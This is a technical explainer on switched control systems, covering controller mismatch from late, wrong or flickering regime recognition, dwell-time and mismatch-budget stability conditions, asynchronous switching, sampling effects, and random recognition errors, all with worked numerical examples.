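# Switching between specialised controllers when the current situation is misrecognised

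## What switching between controllers is and how it becomes unstable

Switching control is used for systems whose behaviour varies too much for one controller to handle well. The engineer designs several controllers, each for one set of conditions, and adds a mechanism that identifies the current conditions and activates the matching controller. Power converters, aircraft engines and precision motion systems all change their dynamics in this way (*Data Informativity for Robust Feedback Rectification of Switched Linear Systems*, 2026). In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, Sun and Jadbabaie (2026) add power grids and autonomous vehicles to the systems that a single controller cannot handle well.

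In an aircraft, for example, the force from a given movement of the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down) grows with the square of the airspeed, so doubling the speed roughly quadruples the force. A controller tuned for slow flight therefore overcorrects in fast flight, and one tuned for fast flight responds too weakly in slow flight. Slow and fast flight are two *regimes*, which are situations the system is actually in, each with its own dynamics. (Many control papers call a regime a mode.) A controller for one regime is a *specialised controller*. The *recogniser* infers the current regime from measurements, and the *supervisor* consists of the recogniser and the rule that decides when to switch. The acting controller is *matched* if it is the one made for the current regime and *mismatched* otherwise.

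### State, feedback and stability

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the system does next. For the aircraft's pitching motion, the state might consist of the pitch rate and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, both measured as deviations from steady flight, so that zero means flying as intended. With feedback, the controller computes its command from measurements of the state, and the command changes the state, which changes the next measurement. The aircraft and controller therefore form a new system, called the closed loop, and stability is a property of this combined system.

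A toy version needs only one number. Let *x* be the aircraft's deviation in pitch, and let it evolve in regular steps:

next *x* = 1.3*x* + *bu*

Here *u* is the elevator command and *b* is the elevator's strength. With no command, the deviation grows by 30% a step. The controller applies a correction proportional to the deviation, *u* = −*kx*, so the rule becomes next *x* = (1.3 − *bk*)*x*. If the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, the deviation dies out. In slow flight, with *b* = 0.1, a controller with *k* = 10 gives a factor of 0.3, and the deviation dies out within a few steps.

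*Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) gives a strict definition of stability for systems that switch. The system is uniformly exponentially stable if there are constants *M* ≥ 1 and β > 0 such that the size of the state at time *t* never exceeds *Me*^(−β*t*) times its initial size, for any starting point and any pattern of switching. The constant *M* is important because it lets the state grow for a while before it shrinks. Careless switching can make a system unstable by building on such temporary growth.

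Engineers usually prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function rather than by solving the equations. This is an energy-like number *V*, computed from the state, that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If *V* keeps falling, the system settles, much as a ball rolling with friction in a bowl ends up at the bottom. For the toy aircraft, *V* = *x*² works because each step with the matched controller multiplies it by 0.09.

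### Instability from the switching itself

Now take two closed loops with a state of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that change continuously in time. The rate of change of the state is *A*₁*x* in one loop and *A*₂*x* in the other, where

*A*₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and *A*₂ = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]].

The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its natural growth rates. For both matrices they all equal −1, so each loop is stable on its own. Under *A*₁, *x*₂ decays, while *x*₁ also decays but is increased by *x*₂ at a rate of ten times *x*₂'s value. From the start (0, 1), *x*₁ rises to about 3.7 after one unit of time, then falls back toward zero as *x*₂ shrinks. *A*₂ swaps the roles, so *x*₁ increases *x*₂.

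If the system alternates between the two loops quickly, the supply never runs out, because each loop refills what the other draws on. The lecture slides for TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* give the general calculation. Over a short cycle of length ε, with half the time spent under each matrix, the state is multiplied by *I* + ε(½*A*₁ + ½*A*₂), where *I* is the identity matrix, plus terms of order ε² that become negligible as ε shrinks. Under fast alternation, the state therefore changes as it would under the average of the two matrices. Here the average is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], which has eigenvalues −6 and +4, and the +4 eigenvalue produces growth by a factor of about 55 per unit of time.

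Even when switching is not infinitely fast but happens every 0.1 units, the state still grows by a factor of about 45 per unit of time. With equal stays in the two loops, the state shrinks from cycle to cycle only when each stay lasts longer than about 3.6 units. This is the idea behind a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. Unequal shares of time can also cause instability. If *A*₂ acts for a fraction *h* of the time under fast alternation, the larger eigenvalue is −1 + 10√(*h*(1 − *h*)), which becomes positive once *h* exceeds about 1%.

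The instability in this example does not require a recognition error. *A*₁ and *A*₂ could describe two regimes, each with its proper controller, and the state would diverge even though the active controller always matched the regime. The matrices could also describe a single regime under two adequate controllers, with a supervisor that keeps switching between them.

Lyapunov functions show how switching can cause instability. *V*₁ = *x*₁² + 50*x*₂² falls steadily under *A*₁, and *V*₂ = 50*x*₁² + *x*₂² falls under *A*₂. But at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, *V*₁ = 1 and *V*₂ = 50. Switching from *A*₁ to *A*₂ there raises the value of the relevant function fiftyfold, and if the next switch comes too soon, the function does not have time to fall back. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), Hespanha and Morse use the same approach in their proof, with one function per loop,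 a known rate of decrease for each, and a constant that bounds the ratio between any two of them. They conclude that a system that switches among stable linear loops stays stable if the switching is slow enough on average. If a single function fell under both matrices, every switching pattern would be stable. No such function exists for *A*₁ and *A*₂, because one pattern diverges.

It is tempting to use the average as a quick safety test, and it works in one direction only. For stability under arbitrary switching, every weighted average of the matrices must be stable, but *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) points to two-dimensional systems that meet this condition and still diverge under certain periodic switching. An unstable average proves that some switching pattern is dangerous, then, while a full set of stable ones leaves the question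 open. (The effect can also run the other way. TU Delft's numerical example has two unstable matrices with a stable average, and alternating between them stabilises the system if the cycle is shorter than about 0.04 units of time.)

### Instability from a wrong controller

A mismatched controller can destabilise a system with no further switching at all. In the toy aircraft, let doubling the speed raise *b* from 0.1 to 0.4, and let the fast-flight controller use *k* = 2.5, so that it too gives a factor of 0.3 in its own regime. The four pairings then multiply the deviation at each step by these factors:

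| | Slow-flight controller (*k* = 10) | Fast-flight controller (*k* = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flight (*b* = 0.1) | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Fast flight (*b* = 0.4) | −2.7 | 0.3 |

Both mismatched pairings are unstable, but one is much worse than the other. The fast-flight controller is too weak for slow flight, so the deviation grows by 5% a step and doubles in about fourteen steps. The slow-flight controller is far too strong for fast flight. Every correction overshoots, so the deviation keeps changing sign and becomes a thousand times larger within seven steps. If the supervisor takes five steps to detect the mismatch, the system can easily recover in the first case but probably not in the second.

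With *N* regimes there are *N*² such pairings, of which only *N* are matched. Sun and Jadbabaie point out that a designer who has a model of each regime can compute all *N*² closed loops in advance. This is worth doing early because it shows which confusions the recogniser must avoid above almost all else and which only degrade performance.

Making the supervisor wait between switches protects against the first source of instability but worsens the second, because a wrong controller stays in the loop for the whole wait. Hespanha and Morse mention that in nonlinear systems, where the state can grow faster as it gets larger, it may grow to infinity before the next switch is allowed.

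### Late, wrong and flickering recognition

*Late* recognition identifies the right regime, but only after the old controller has been running in the new regime for a while. Legat, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Planar Switched Systems under Delayed Event Detection*, compute the exact delay that can be tolerated in systems with two regimes, a two-dimensional state and a common resting point. Late recognition can also be harmless. In *Data-driven mode detection and stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* (2023), the recogniser starts a new search only when a test on the measurements fails, and the regime may change while the test still passes. The controller then no longer matches the regime, but the analysis shows that the closed loop keeps its stability properties.

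Recognition is *wrong* when the recogniser identifies a regime that the system is not in. This can happen after a real change or without one. Unlike late recognition, wrong recognition can continue indefinitely, because the recogniser may keep confirming its own result.

A *flickering* recogniser alternates between regimes. This combines both sources of instability, since each change adds a switch and may add a period under the wrong controller. *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019) warns that repeated switching at the wrong moments can make the state grow without bound, even when every subsystem is stable.

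Tuning a recogniser to reduce lateness increases flickering, and vice versa. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), a recogniser that gives much weight to recent errors will switch controllers needlessly when a disturbance hits the output, while one that gives more weight to the longer record switches less but responds slowly when the system itself changes. Hysteresis, which permits a switch only when another controller is better by a set margin, reduces this trade-off but does not remove it. In the stability calculation, the effect of late or wrong recognition depends on how long the mismatch lasts. *Stability analysis of sampled-data switched systems with quantization* (2015) derives a stability condition from the *total mismatch time*, which is the sum of all the time during which the controller's regime differs from the system's.

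### How wrong control affects recognition

The recogniser is part of the feedback loop. It measures a system that the active controller is influencing, so choosing the wrong controller changes the measurements used for the next choice.

Suppose the toy aircraft's recogniser predicts the next deviation once with *b* = 0.1 and once with *b* = 0.4, then picks the regime whose prediction is closer to the measured deviation. The two predictions differ by 0.3 times the size of the command, which is three times the current deviation under the slow-flight controller but only three quarters of it under the fast-flight controller. Sensor noise may hide the smaller gap but not the larger one, so how easily the regimes can be told apart depends on which controller is acting. When the deviation is near zero, the gap nearly vanishes under either controller. A well-controlled aircraft in smooth air therefore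 gives its recogniser almost no information about the regime, which is why Sun and Jadbabaie add a small random signal to the command.

A wrong controller in this example makes the deviation grow, which widens the gap and exposes the mistake. This feedback helps only while one of the models remains accurate, and a large excursion can carry a real aircraft to where none of them predicts well. In *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control*, Fekri, Athans and Pascoal (2006) examine a recogniser that turns the prediction errors of several models into probabilities. They report from thousands of simulations that it performs very well while its assumptions hold or nearly hold. When the assumptions fail badly, they write, the errors far exceed their expected size, the probabilities become "confused", and the control deteriorates and on rare occasions goes unstable. Their account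 covers assumptions violated for any reason, and a mismatched controller could plausibly violate them by throwing the state far from its normal range.

After the supervisor removes a bad controller, the next one starts from the disturbed state it left behind. A good controller may therefore look bad unless the supervisor corrects for that state. Sun and Jadbabaie estimate the starting state of each trial from its first few measurements and subtract its effect. This correction does not undo the physical disturbance. In their worst-case bound, the energy of the state during the search still grows exponentially in roughly *N* log *N*. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) calls the problem of identifying the system largely open when some regimes are unstable and nobody controls when they change.

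### From gain scheduling to learned gates

Gain scheduling, the oldest widely used form of the arrangement, avoids most of this. On an aircraft, a separate sensor measures dynamic pressure, a combination of air density and speed. The flight computer recognises the situation by looking up that pressure in a table of controller settings worked out for different pressures, and interpolates between them.

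Multiple-model adaptive control has no such outside variable and, as Fekri and colleagues explain, must infer the regime from the system's own measurements. The classical version runs one predictor per regime, uses the prediction errors to compute the probability *P*ₖ that regime *k* is the true one, and applies a weighted sum of all the controllers' commands, *u* = *P*₁*u*₁ + … + *P*ₙ*u*ₙ. Supervisory designs, mostly from the 1990s onward, choose a single controller and keep it for a while. *AURORA* (2025), a system that redesigns its own controller after diagnosing a fault in performance, still relies on the stability argument from that period and needs the switching rate to stay bounded.

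A learned gate also blends the controllers, but a neural network computes the weights directly from its inputs. This network is usually trained together with the specialised sub-networks (the experts) that it weights. The designer no longer has to write down a model of each regime, but an engineer also loses the explicit predictions behind the weights, which could be compared with the measurements.

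Routing between language models is further still from control engineering, because the router chooses a whole model for each request and no physical state diverges when it chooses badly. Stability in the strict sense does not apply to self-contained requests, since a wrong choice produces a poor answer or an unnecessary expense and the next request starts afresh. Sun and Jadbabaie make the same distinction between their problem and the standard multi-armed bandit, a learning problem of repeated choices in which one round does not affect the next. In long conversations and multi-step tasks, however, a weak model's mistaken answer stays in the transcript, or in a file that the task depends on, and becomes part of the input for later answers and possibly for the router's next decision. Whether the effect of a wrong choice fades or compounds over the following steps is a stability question in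 a looser sense, but there is no agreed measure of distance from the desired state and so no ready-made Lyapunov function.

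## Calculating how much mismatch a system can survive

A system can stay stable even if a mismatched controller sometimes acts on it, as long as the matched controllers run long enough in between to undo the resulting growth in the state. The maximum share of time that can be mismatched depends on how fast the state grows under the wrong controller and how fast it shrinks under the right one. An engineer with a model of each regime can calculate both rates, then use them to find this maximum and how quickly the recogniser has to react.

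### The table of controllers and regimes

The calculation starts with a table of every controller against every regime, which Sun and Jadbabaie also compute in advance. Take a system with a single state *x* and an actuator that can reverse:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *bu*

In the normal regime *b* = +1. In the reversed regime *b* = −1, so every command has the opposite of its usual effect, as in a motor with swapped leads. Without a command, *x* grows in both regimes. The normal regime's controller is *u* = −3*x*, and the reversed regime's is *u* = +3*x*.

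Let *V* = *x*². Its rate of change is 2*x* times d*x*/d*t*, so in a closed loop d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, *V* changes at 2*a* times its current value. With time in seconds, the four pairings are:

| | Controller *u* = −3*x* | Controller *u* = +3*x* |
|---|---|---|
| Normal regime (*b* = +1) | Matched: d*x*/d*t* = −2*x*, *V* decays at rate 4 | Mismatched: d*x*/d*t* = 4*x*, *V* grows at rate 8 |
| Reversed regime (*b* = −1) | Mismatched: d*x*/d*t* = 4*x*, *V* grows at rate 8 | Matched: d*x*/d*t* = −2*x*, *V* decays at rate 4 |

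Both mismatched pairs are unstable. During a tenth of a second of mismatch, *V* more than doubles, and the matched controller then takes two tenths of a second to return it to its earlier value. The system needs a recogniser because no compromise controller *u* = −*kx* can stabilise both regimes. Such a controller gives d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *bk*)*x*, which is stable in the normal regime only if *k* > 1 and in the reversed regime only if *k* < −1.

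With several state variables, the entry for regime *p* and controller *q* is the matrix *A*ₚ + *B*ₚ*K*_q, where *A*ₚ describes the regime's own dynamics, *B*ₚ the effect of the commands and *K*_q the controller's gains. An eigenvalue with a positive real part marks the pair as unstable. Eigenvalues only describe growth in the long run, however, and the budget needs a rate that holds at every instant. For a Lyapunov function *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a symmetric matrix that makes *V* positive for every nonzero state, this is the smallest number α for which

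(*A*ₚ + *B*ₚ*K*_q)ᵀ*P* + *P*(*A*ₚ + *B*ₚ*K*_q) − α*P*

has no positive eigenvalue. If α is negative, *V* always falls at rate −α or faster. If it is positive, *V* may rise, but never faster than α.

These entries depend heavily on the choice of *V*. The stable loop *A*₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has eigenvalues of −1, yet the sum of squares *x*₁² + *x*₂² can rise under it at a rate of up to 8. With *x*₁² + 50*x*₂² instead, α is about −0.59. An engineer who finds a positive entry for a matched pair should therefore try another *P* before redesigning the controller. A negative entry for a mismatched pair means that the confusion slows the system's recovery but does not destabilise it.

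### The mismatch budget

Suppose that the reversible system runs for a period *T* and that the acting controller is mismatched for a total time *m* within it. The mismatched stretches multiply *V* by *e*^(8*m*) and the matched stretches multiply it by *e*^(−4(*T* − *m*)), so

*V*(*T*) = *V*(0) × *e*^(8*m* − 4(*T* − *m*)).

*V* ends up smaller than it began if 8*m* < 4(*T* − *m*), which means that *m* must be less than one third of *T*. In general, if *V* decays at rate *d* when matched and grows at rate *g* when mismatched, the condition is

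mismatched share of time < *d* / (*d* + *g*).

If the mismatched share stays below this limit by a fixed margin, the state goes to zero in the long run, but recovery slows well before the limit. When the controller is mismatched 30% of the time, *V* still decays, but at an average rate of 0.4 instead of 4. At 40%, *V* grows at an average rate of 0.8.

The order of the stretches does not appear in the formula, and neither does the reason for the mismatch. A false alarm that puts the wrong controller in charge for 0.2 seconds uses as much of the budget as a real change that the recogniser notices 0.2 seconds late. Some late detections can also take longer than others, as long as the total stays within the limit. (When the errors are random, the expected value of *V* needs a separate calculation.)

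### From detection delay to the time between regime changes

Now let the recogniser take 0.2 seconds to notice each change of regime and make no other errors. During the delay, *V* grows by a factor of *e*^1.6, or about 5. The matched controller works at half that rate and needs 0.4 seconds to undo the growth. Regime changes must therefore be more than 0.6 seconds apart on average. With a detection delay Δ, the general condition is

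average time between regime changes > (*g* + *d*)Δ / *d*.

If changes come regularly every 0.5 seconds, *V* grows by about 49% from one change to the next and the system diverges. If they come every 0.7 seconds, *V* shrinks by about a third. The average time between changes is enough to determine stability here because each change causes at most 0.2 seconds of mismatch, even in a burst. The acting controller is always the one suited to the regime 0.2 seconds earlier, so a mismatch is possible only if the regime has changed within the last 0.2 seconds.

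The designer of a supervisor can make it wait between switches but usually can't control how often the regime changes. It is then more useful to solve the condition for the delay the system can tolerate. If the regime changes every 3 seconds on average, the delay must average less than 1 second. Engineers should be wary of this result, because *x* grows by a factor of about 55 in a full second of mismatch. In the model *x* still returns to zero, but a real system may reach a physical limit first.

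### When no single Lyapunov function works

In the reversible system, *V* = *x*² decreases under both matched pairs, so it is a common Lyapunov function. If the engineer cannot find one, the analysis needs a separate function for each regime, and the Lyapunov value can jump when the regime changes, as it did for *A*₁ and *A*₂.

Suppose that each regime change multiplies this number by at most μ = 1.5 and that the rates and the delay are as before. In a cycle of length τ, the exponent of *V* increases by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for the jump and by 1.6 for the mismatch, then decreases by 4(τ − 0.2). The total is negative only if τ exceeds 0.70 seconds. The condition becomes

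average time between regime changes > (ln μ + (*g* + *d*)Δ) / *d*.

*Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) expresses the same balance in terms of rates. If ρ is the share of time the system spends in unstable pairings, the sum (ln μ)/τ + *g*ρ − *d*(1 − ρ) must be negative. Because this sum depends on the logarithm of μ, the system can tolerate even a poor match between the functions. Increasing μ from 1.5 to 50 would raise the required spacing from 0.70 to about 1.6 seconds.

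### Dwell time and average dwell time

A *dwell time* τ, the minimum time between switches, rules out even one quick pair of switches in an otherwise calm pattern. Hespanha and Morse's *average dwell time* is more lenient. If *N*(*s*, *t*) is the number of switches between times *s* and *t*, they require

*N*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *N*₀ + (*t* − *s*)/τ

for every interval. The constant *N*₀ is the chatter bound, which limits how many switches can come in a burst. With τ = 0.7 seconds and *N*₀ = 3, for example, a system may switch up to 13 times in any 7 seconds, and three of those switches may come almost at once. Quick switches have to be balanced by slower ones elsewhere.

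The theorem of Hespanha and Morse concerns a set of stable linear closed loops, each of which shrinks its state faster than *e*^(−λ₀*t*) in the long run. The set may be infinite if it is closed and bounded. For any rate λ with 0 ≤ λ < λ₀, they prove that there is a finite threshold τ\* such that, if the average dwell time is at least τ\*, the state shrinks at rate λ or faster, up to a constant factor. The same τ\* works for every allowed switching pattern and any chatter bound.

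In the proof, each loop's Lyapunov function decays at rate 2λ₀ while the loop is active, and μ bounds the ratio between any two functions. After *N* switches between *s* and *t*,

*V*(*t*) ≤ μ^*N* × *e*^(−2λ₀(*t* − *s*)) × *V*(*s*).

Putting the limit on *N* into this inequality gives

*V*(*t*) ≤ μ^*N*₀ × *e*^(−(2λ₀ − (ln μ)/τ)(*t* − *s*)) × *V*(*s*).

Hespanha and Morse don't give a formula for the threshold, but τ\* = (ln μ)/(2(λ₀ − λ)) follows from this line. The chatter bound *N*₀ affects only the constant factor μ^*N*₀, so it doesn't affect whether the state converges to zero, but a large *N*₀ allows the state to move far from zero before it converges.

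The threshold is the same for every loop, even though some loops settle faster than others. *The issue of transients in leakage-based model reference adaptive control* (Tao, Roy and Baldi, 2020) uses a more flexible version in which each regime has its own average dwell time and chatter bound. If the next regime is known in advance, the threshold can also depend on both the current regime and the next one.

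Separate dwell times for slow and fast flight can shorten the required stay, as the toy aircraft shows. Its factors are 0.3 when matched and 1.05 or −2.7 when mismatched. Suppose the recogniser takes five steps to detect a change. After a change to slow flight, the deviation grows by 28% during the delay, and a single matched step more than reverses this growth. After a change to fast flight, it grows about 140-fold, and reversing that takes five matched steps. A stay of six steps in slow flight and ten in fast flight is therefore enough, whereas a common dwell time would require ten in both.

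### Asynchronous switching

Hespanha and Morse assume that every closed loop in the set is stable. This fits a supervisor that recognises each regime instantly, but one that recognises it late leaves the system in an unstable loop for a while. Control researchers call this *asynchronous switching*, because the controller and the regime change at different times.

Zhang and Gao (2010), in *Asynchronously switched control of switched linear systems with average dwell time*, extended the theory to this case by allowing the Lyapunov-like function to increase for part of the time that a regime is active. They calculated the minimum average dwell time and the controller gains from the function's rates of increase and decrease and the longest delay. Their results cover both continuous and discrete time.

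Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A novel Lyapunov function for a non-weighted L2 gain*, call that work seminal but find its Lyapunov function awkward because it jumps when the regime changes, even though the old controller is still acting. They keep the old function until the controller changes too, and require that the value not increase when the function changes. Without upward jumps, the minimum time between regime changes is (*g* + *d*)Δ/*d*, which gives the 0.6 seconds of the reversible system. However, the engineer has to find time-varying functions that satisfy a set of matrix inequalities, which may have no solution for the chosen rates. In their numerical example, a growth rate of 0.26, a decay rate of 0.2 and a delay of up to 2 time units give a minimum of 4.6 units between changes.

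Yuan and colleagues also show what happens near the limit when disturbances act on the system. They use the L₂ gain, which compares the size of the output with the size of the disturbance, each measured as the square root of the total squared signal over time. With a minimum spacing τ between changes, delayed switching multiplies their bound on this gain by

√( *d*τ*e*^((*g* + *d*)Δ) / (*d*τ − (*g* + *d*)Δ) ).

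The denominator goes to zero as τ approaches the stability limit, so the bound goes to infinity. For *d* = 4, *g* = 8 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the factor is about 8.8 at a spacing of 0.7 seconds and 4.7 at 1.2 seconds. Even with very rare changes, it stays above 3.3. In Yuan and colleagues' numerical example, a spacing of 5.6 units, about a fifth more than the minimum, still raises the bound from about 1.3 to 4.8. A system that barely meets its dwell-time condition may therefore be stable but perform badly in rough conditions.

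Some analyses set separate conditions on the share of mismatched time and the number of jumps. *Stabilization of 2D discrete switched systems with state delays under asynchronous switching* (Huang and Xiang, 2012) does this for systems whose state varies along two directions, as in image processing. The designer picks an overall decay rate λ\* that the system should keep despite the mismatch. The ratio of matched to mismatched time must then be at least (*g* + λ\*)/(*d* − λ\*), and the average dwell time must exceed the logarithm of the jump factor divided by λ\*. The jump factor is the product of two smaller factors, because the function may jump once when the regime changes and again when the controller switches to match it.

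With the reversible system's rates and λ\* = 1, the matched time must be at least three times the mismatched time. A delay of 0.2 seconds then requires 0.8 seconds between changes, which is more than enough for a total jump factor of 1.5. Lowering λ\* to about 0.58 reduces the requirement back to 0.70 seconds. So Huang and Xiang's two-part test is no stricter than the combined formula if the designer chooses λ\* well, and it is easier to use when separate teams are responsible for the recogniser and the controllers.

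*Resilient Control for Networked Switched Systems With/Without ACK* (2025) applies the same kind of budget to networks under denial-of-service attack. An attack can block communication, so the controller may miss a regime change for several samples. The condition requires the product of one decay factor for every matched sample, one growth factor for every mismatched sample and the jump constants to be at most 1. This is the calculation above in discrete steps, with the longest possible run of mismatched samples in place of the delay. If the designer arranges the switching so that mismatch occurs only during attacks, a shorter dwell time is enough.

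Delay from sources other than recognition can also use up the margin. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), delay lowers the decay rate. The system in its numerical example requires an average dwell time of 1.30 seconds without delay or adaptation, and a map of stable and unstable runs shows the required dwell time rising steadily as the delay increases. Continual adaptation of the controller also lowers the decay rate in the paper's formula. A system can be unstable even if its switching rate is within the limit calculated without delay and its delay is within the limit calculated without switching.

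### When the controller learns the regime only at sampling instants

Even a perfect recogniser causes mismatch if it reports only at intervals. *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Sampled-Data Switched Linear Systems* (Wakaiki and Yamamoto, 2018) analyses a controller that receives the state and the current regime once every sampling period *T*ₛ. If the regime changes between two samples, the controller keeps using the old gains until the next sample. The measurements are also quantised (rounded to a limited set of values), so the state can at best settle in a small region around zero.

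They assume a common Lyapunov function for the matched pairs. With sampling, this no longer guarantees stability, because the function can rise between a regime change and the next sample. Wakaiki and Yamamoto therefore bound its rate of change in both situations, which gives a decay rate *C*_P when matched and a growth rate *D*_P when mismatched. The state reaches the small region if the total mismatch time up to every time *t* is at most *Lt*, for some constant *L* below

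*C*_P / (*C*_P + *D*_P).

This is the budget of the reversible system again, now with bounds on the rates instead of exact values.

A limit on total mismatch time still allows one long mismatch to push the state back out of the region after a long period with little or no mismatch. *Stability analysis of sampled-data switched systems with quantization*, the longer version of the work, therefore adds a limit on bursts. From any moment *T*₀ at which the controller is mismatched, the mismatch time up to *t* may not exceed *f* + *L*(*t* − *T*₀), where *f* = 2 ln κ / (*C*_P + *D*_P) and κ is the factor by which the region may expand.

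With the reversible system's rates, keeping *x* within five times its starting value gives *f* = (ln 5)/6, or about 0.27 seconds. If *L* is just under one third, a single unbroken mismatch may last about 0.4 seconds. An engineer can use both limits as a specification for a recogniser and check them against a log of the true and recognised regimes.

The mismatch limit also gives a minimum dwell time. Each regime change causes less than one sampling period of mismatch, so if changes are at least *n* periods apart, the mismatched share is below 1/*n*. Choosing *n* ≥ 1 + *D*_P/*C*_P therefore keeps this share within the limit. This is the earlier delay formula with the sampling period as the delay. If the regime can change every period, it can change just after each sample, leaving the controller wrong nearly all the time even though every report is correct.

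The numerical example in *Stability analysis of sampled-data switched systems with quantization* has two regimes and a sampling period of 0.025 time units. Both mismatched pairs are unstable, with largest eigenvalues of about 4.5 and 4.8. The calculation bounds the growth rate at about 19.9 and the decay rate at about 0.27, so the tolerable share of mismatch is 1.3%, compared with 33% for the reversible system. The required dwell time is 76 samples, or 1.9 time units. A recogniser that is wrong 2% of the time would fail this test, though it would easily pass for the reversible system.

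### Excursions and actuator limits

All of these conditions concern the long run, but how far the state travels in the meantime is often more urgent in practice. In the reversible system, one delay of 0.2 seconds makes *x* grow by a factor of 2.2. Three regime changes at intervals of 0.2 seconds keep the controller mismatched for 0.6 seconds and make *x* grow elevenfold, even if the average dwell time is comfortably long.

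Raising the controller gain from 3 to 10 increases the share of time the system can tolerate mismatch from 33% to 45%, because the matched decay rate of *V* rises to 18 and the mismatched growth rate to 22. But the excursions also get worse, with *x* now growing ninefold during a delay of 0.2 seconds. Comparing designs only by how much mismatch they tolerate would therefore favour the more dangerous one.

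Large excursions also make the calculation unreliable, because real actuators have limits. Suppose that *u* in the reversible system cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. Once *x* passes 1, the system's own growth is stronger than any available command, and no controller can bring it back. Starting from *x* = 0.1, the wrong controller reaches that point in about 0.71 seconds. Under the linear budget, 1.42 seconds with the right controller would repair the damage, but in this system no amount of time would. For a system with such limits, the engineer needs to know both the long-run share of mismatch it can survive and the longest single mismatch it can survive from the worst expected starting point. The second is usually the stricter limit when regime changes are rare.

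### Why the limits are often too strict

A condition of this kind is *sufficient* for stability, so a system that meets it is stable if the model is right. A system that violates it may be unstable, or the calculation may have been too pessimistic to show that it is stable.

The reversible system is an exception because it has a single state variable. *V* therefore changes at exactly the calculated rates, and a long-run mismatched share above one third makes the system diverge. With two or more state variables, the growth rate is a worst case over all directions of the state. The calculation applies this rate throughout the mismatch, although the state may spend little time in the worst direction. It also applies the jump factor μ in full at every switch, which is likewise a worst case.

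The gap can be measured for the alternating loops *A*₁ and *A*₂, whose true limit for equal stays is known to be about 3.6 time units. The functions *x*₁² + 50*x*₂² and 50*x*₁² + *x*₂² each decay at a rate of at least 0.59 under their own loop and differ by a factor of at most 50, so the formula (ln μ)/*d* gives a required stay of 6.7 units. Replacing 50 by 400 in both functions makes the jump larger but raises the decay rate to 1.5, which lowers the required stay to 4.0 units, so most of the apparent instability came from a poor choice of functions.

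A computer can search for better functions. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) does this with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Converse theorems, such as those in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024), start from stability and prove that suitable functions exist, but knowing they exist does not tell an engineer how to find them.

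The 76 samples in Wakaiki and Yamamoto's example have a similar explanation. Their estimate of the mismatch time is nearly exact, since a regime that changes just after every *n*th sample produces a mismatched share close to 1/*n*. The result is pessimistic because of the rates. Wakaiki and Yamamoto attribute this mainly to the growth bound, which is calculated for the worst possible trajectory whenever a mismatch occurs. In their simulations, the state stayed much closer to zero than the calculated region required. For a rough comparison, the eigenvalues of the closed loops, without sampling or rounding, give a growth rate of about 9.6 for *V* and a decay rate of about 0.5. With these rates, the same formula gives 20 samples instead of 76. This is not a safe limit, because eigenvalues don't capture short-term growth, but it shows how much the worst-case rates can add. Wakaiki and Yamamoto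 expect separate Lyapunov functions and an average dwell time to reduce the excess.

When a design fails the calculation, it makes sense to look for a switching pattern that makes the system diverge, starting with regular alternation at different speeds. Finding one is enough to reject the design. If the search finds none, the true limit probably lies between the fastest patterns tried and the calculated threshold, and a better Lyapunov function may close the gap. For *A*₁ and *A*₂, the better pair of functions leaves only the range from about 3.6 to 4.0 units undecided.

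The worst case covers every direction of the state and every permitted switching pattern, but only for the matrices the engineer entered, so it doesn't protect against a wrong model. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) points out that computing a suitable dwell time typically requires full knowledge of the dynamics, and that without it the dwell time has to be determined from data while the system is running. An engineer with approximate models can recalculate the table over the plausible range of each parameter and use the fastest growth and slowest decay found, but this doesn't cover regimes that were left out of the table.

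## Why recognition accuracy alone does not settle stability

Two recognisers can be right equally often, yet one keeps the system stable and the other does not. The mismatch budget cannot show this difference, because it only adds up the time under the wrong controller. If recognition errors are random, an engineer also needs to know how far the state travels in an unlucky run, which depends on the timing of the errors as well as their number. This question can be overlooked because of a split in the research that Aberkane and Kinnaert describe in *Threshold Selection Based on Closed-loop Performance for Fault Detection Schemes* (2008). Designers of fault detectors judge them by delay and false alarms without considering the effect on the control loop, while controller designers typically assume a perfect detector.

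### Typical runs and the mean square

If the recogniser in the system with the reversible actuator chooses a controller every 0.1 seconds, a matched step multiplies *x* by *e*^(−0.2), or about 0.819, and a mismatched step multiplies it by *e*^0.4, or about 1.492. In this example, each choice is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others.

Over a long run, the share of wrong steps approaches *p*, so the logarithm of *x* changes by an average of 0.4*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) per step. This average is negative if *p* is below one third, the same limit as in the mismatch budget. Below that limit, *x* goes to zero in practically every run, a property called almost-sure stability.

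Mean-square stability is stricter. Ogura, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2015), in *State feedback control of Markov jump linear systems with hidden-Markov mode observation*, define it as the existence of constants *C* > 0 and λ < 1 such that the expected squared size of the state after *k* steps is at most *C*λ^*k* times its initial value. In the example, a matched step multiplies *x*² by 0.670 and a mismatched step multiplies it by 2.226. The expected square therefore shrinks only if

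0.670(1 − *p*) + 2.226*p* < 1,

which requires *p* to be below about 21%.

At an error rate of 25%, which lies between the two limits, a typical run shrinks by 5% a step. After 100 steps, or ten seconds, the median *x* is below 1% of its starting value, but the expected square of *x* has grown about 310-fold. Most of that growth comes from runs in which at least half the steps were wrong. Fewer than one run in ten million is of this kind, but in each of them *x* has grown by a factor of at least 22,000. An engineer who simulates ten thousand runs will almost certainly see none of them, and will probably underestimate the growth of the mean square by a large factor.

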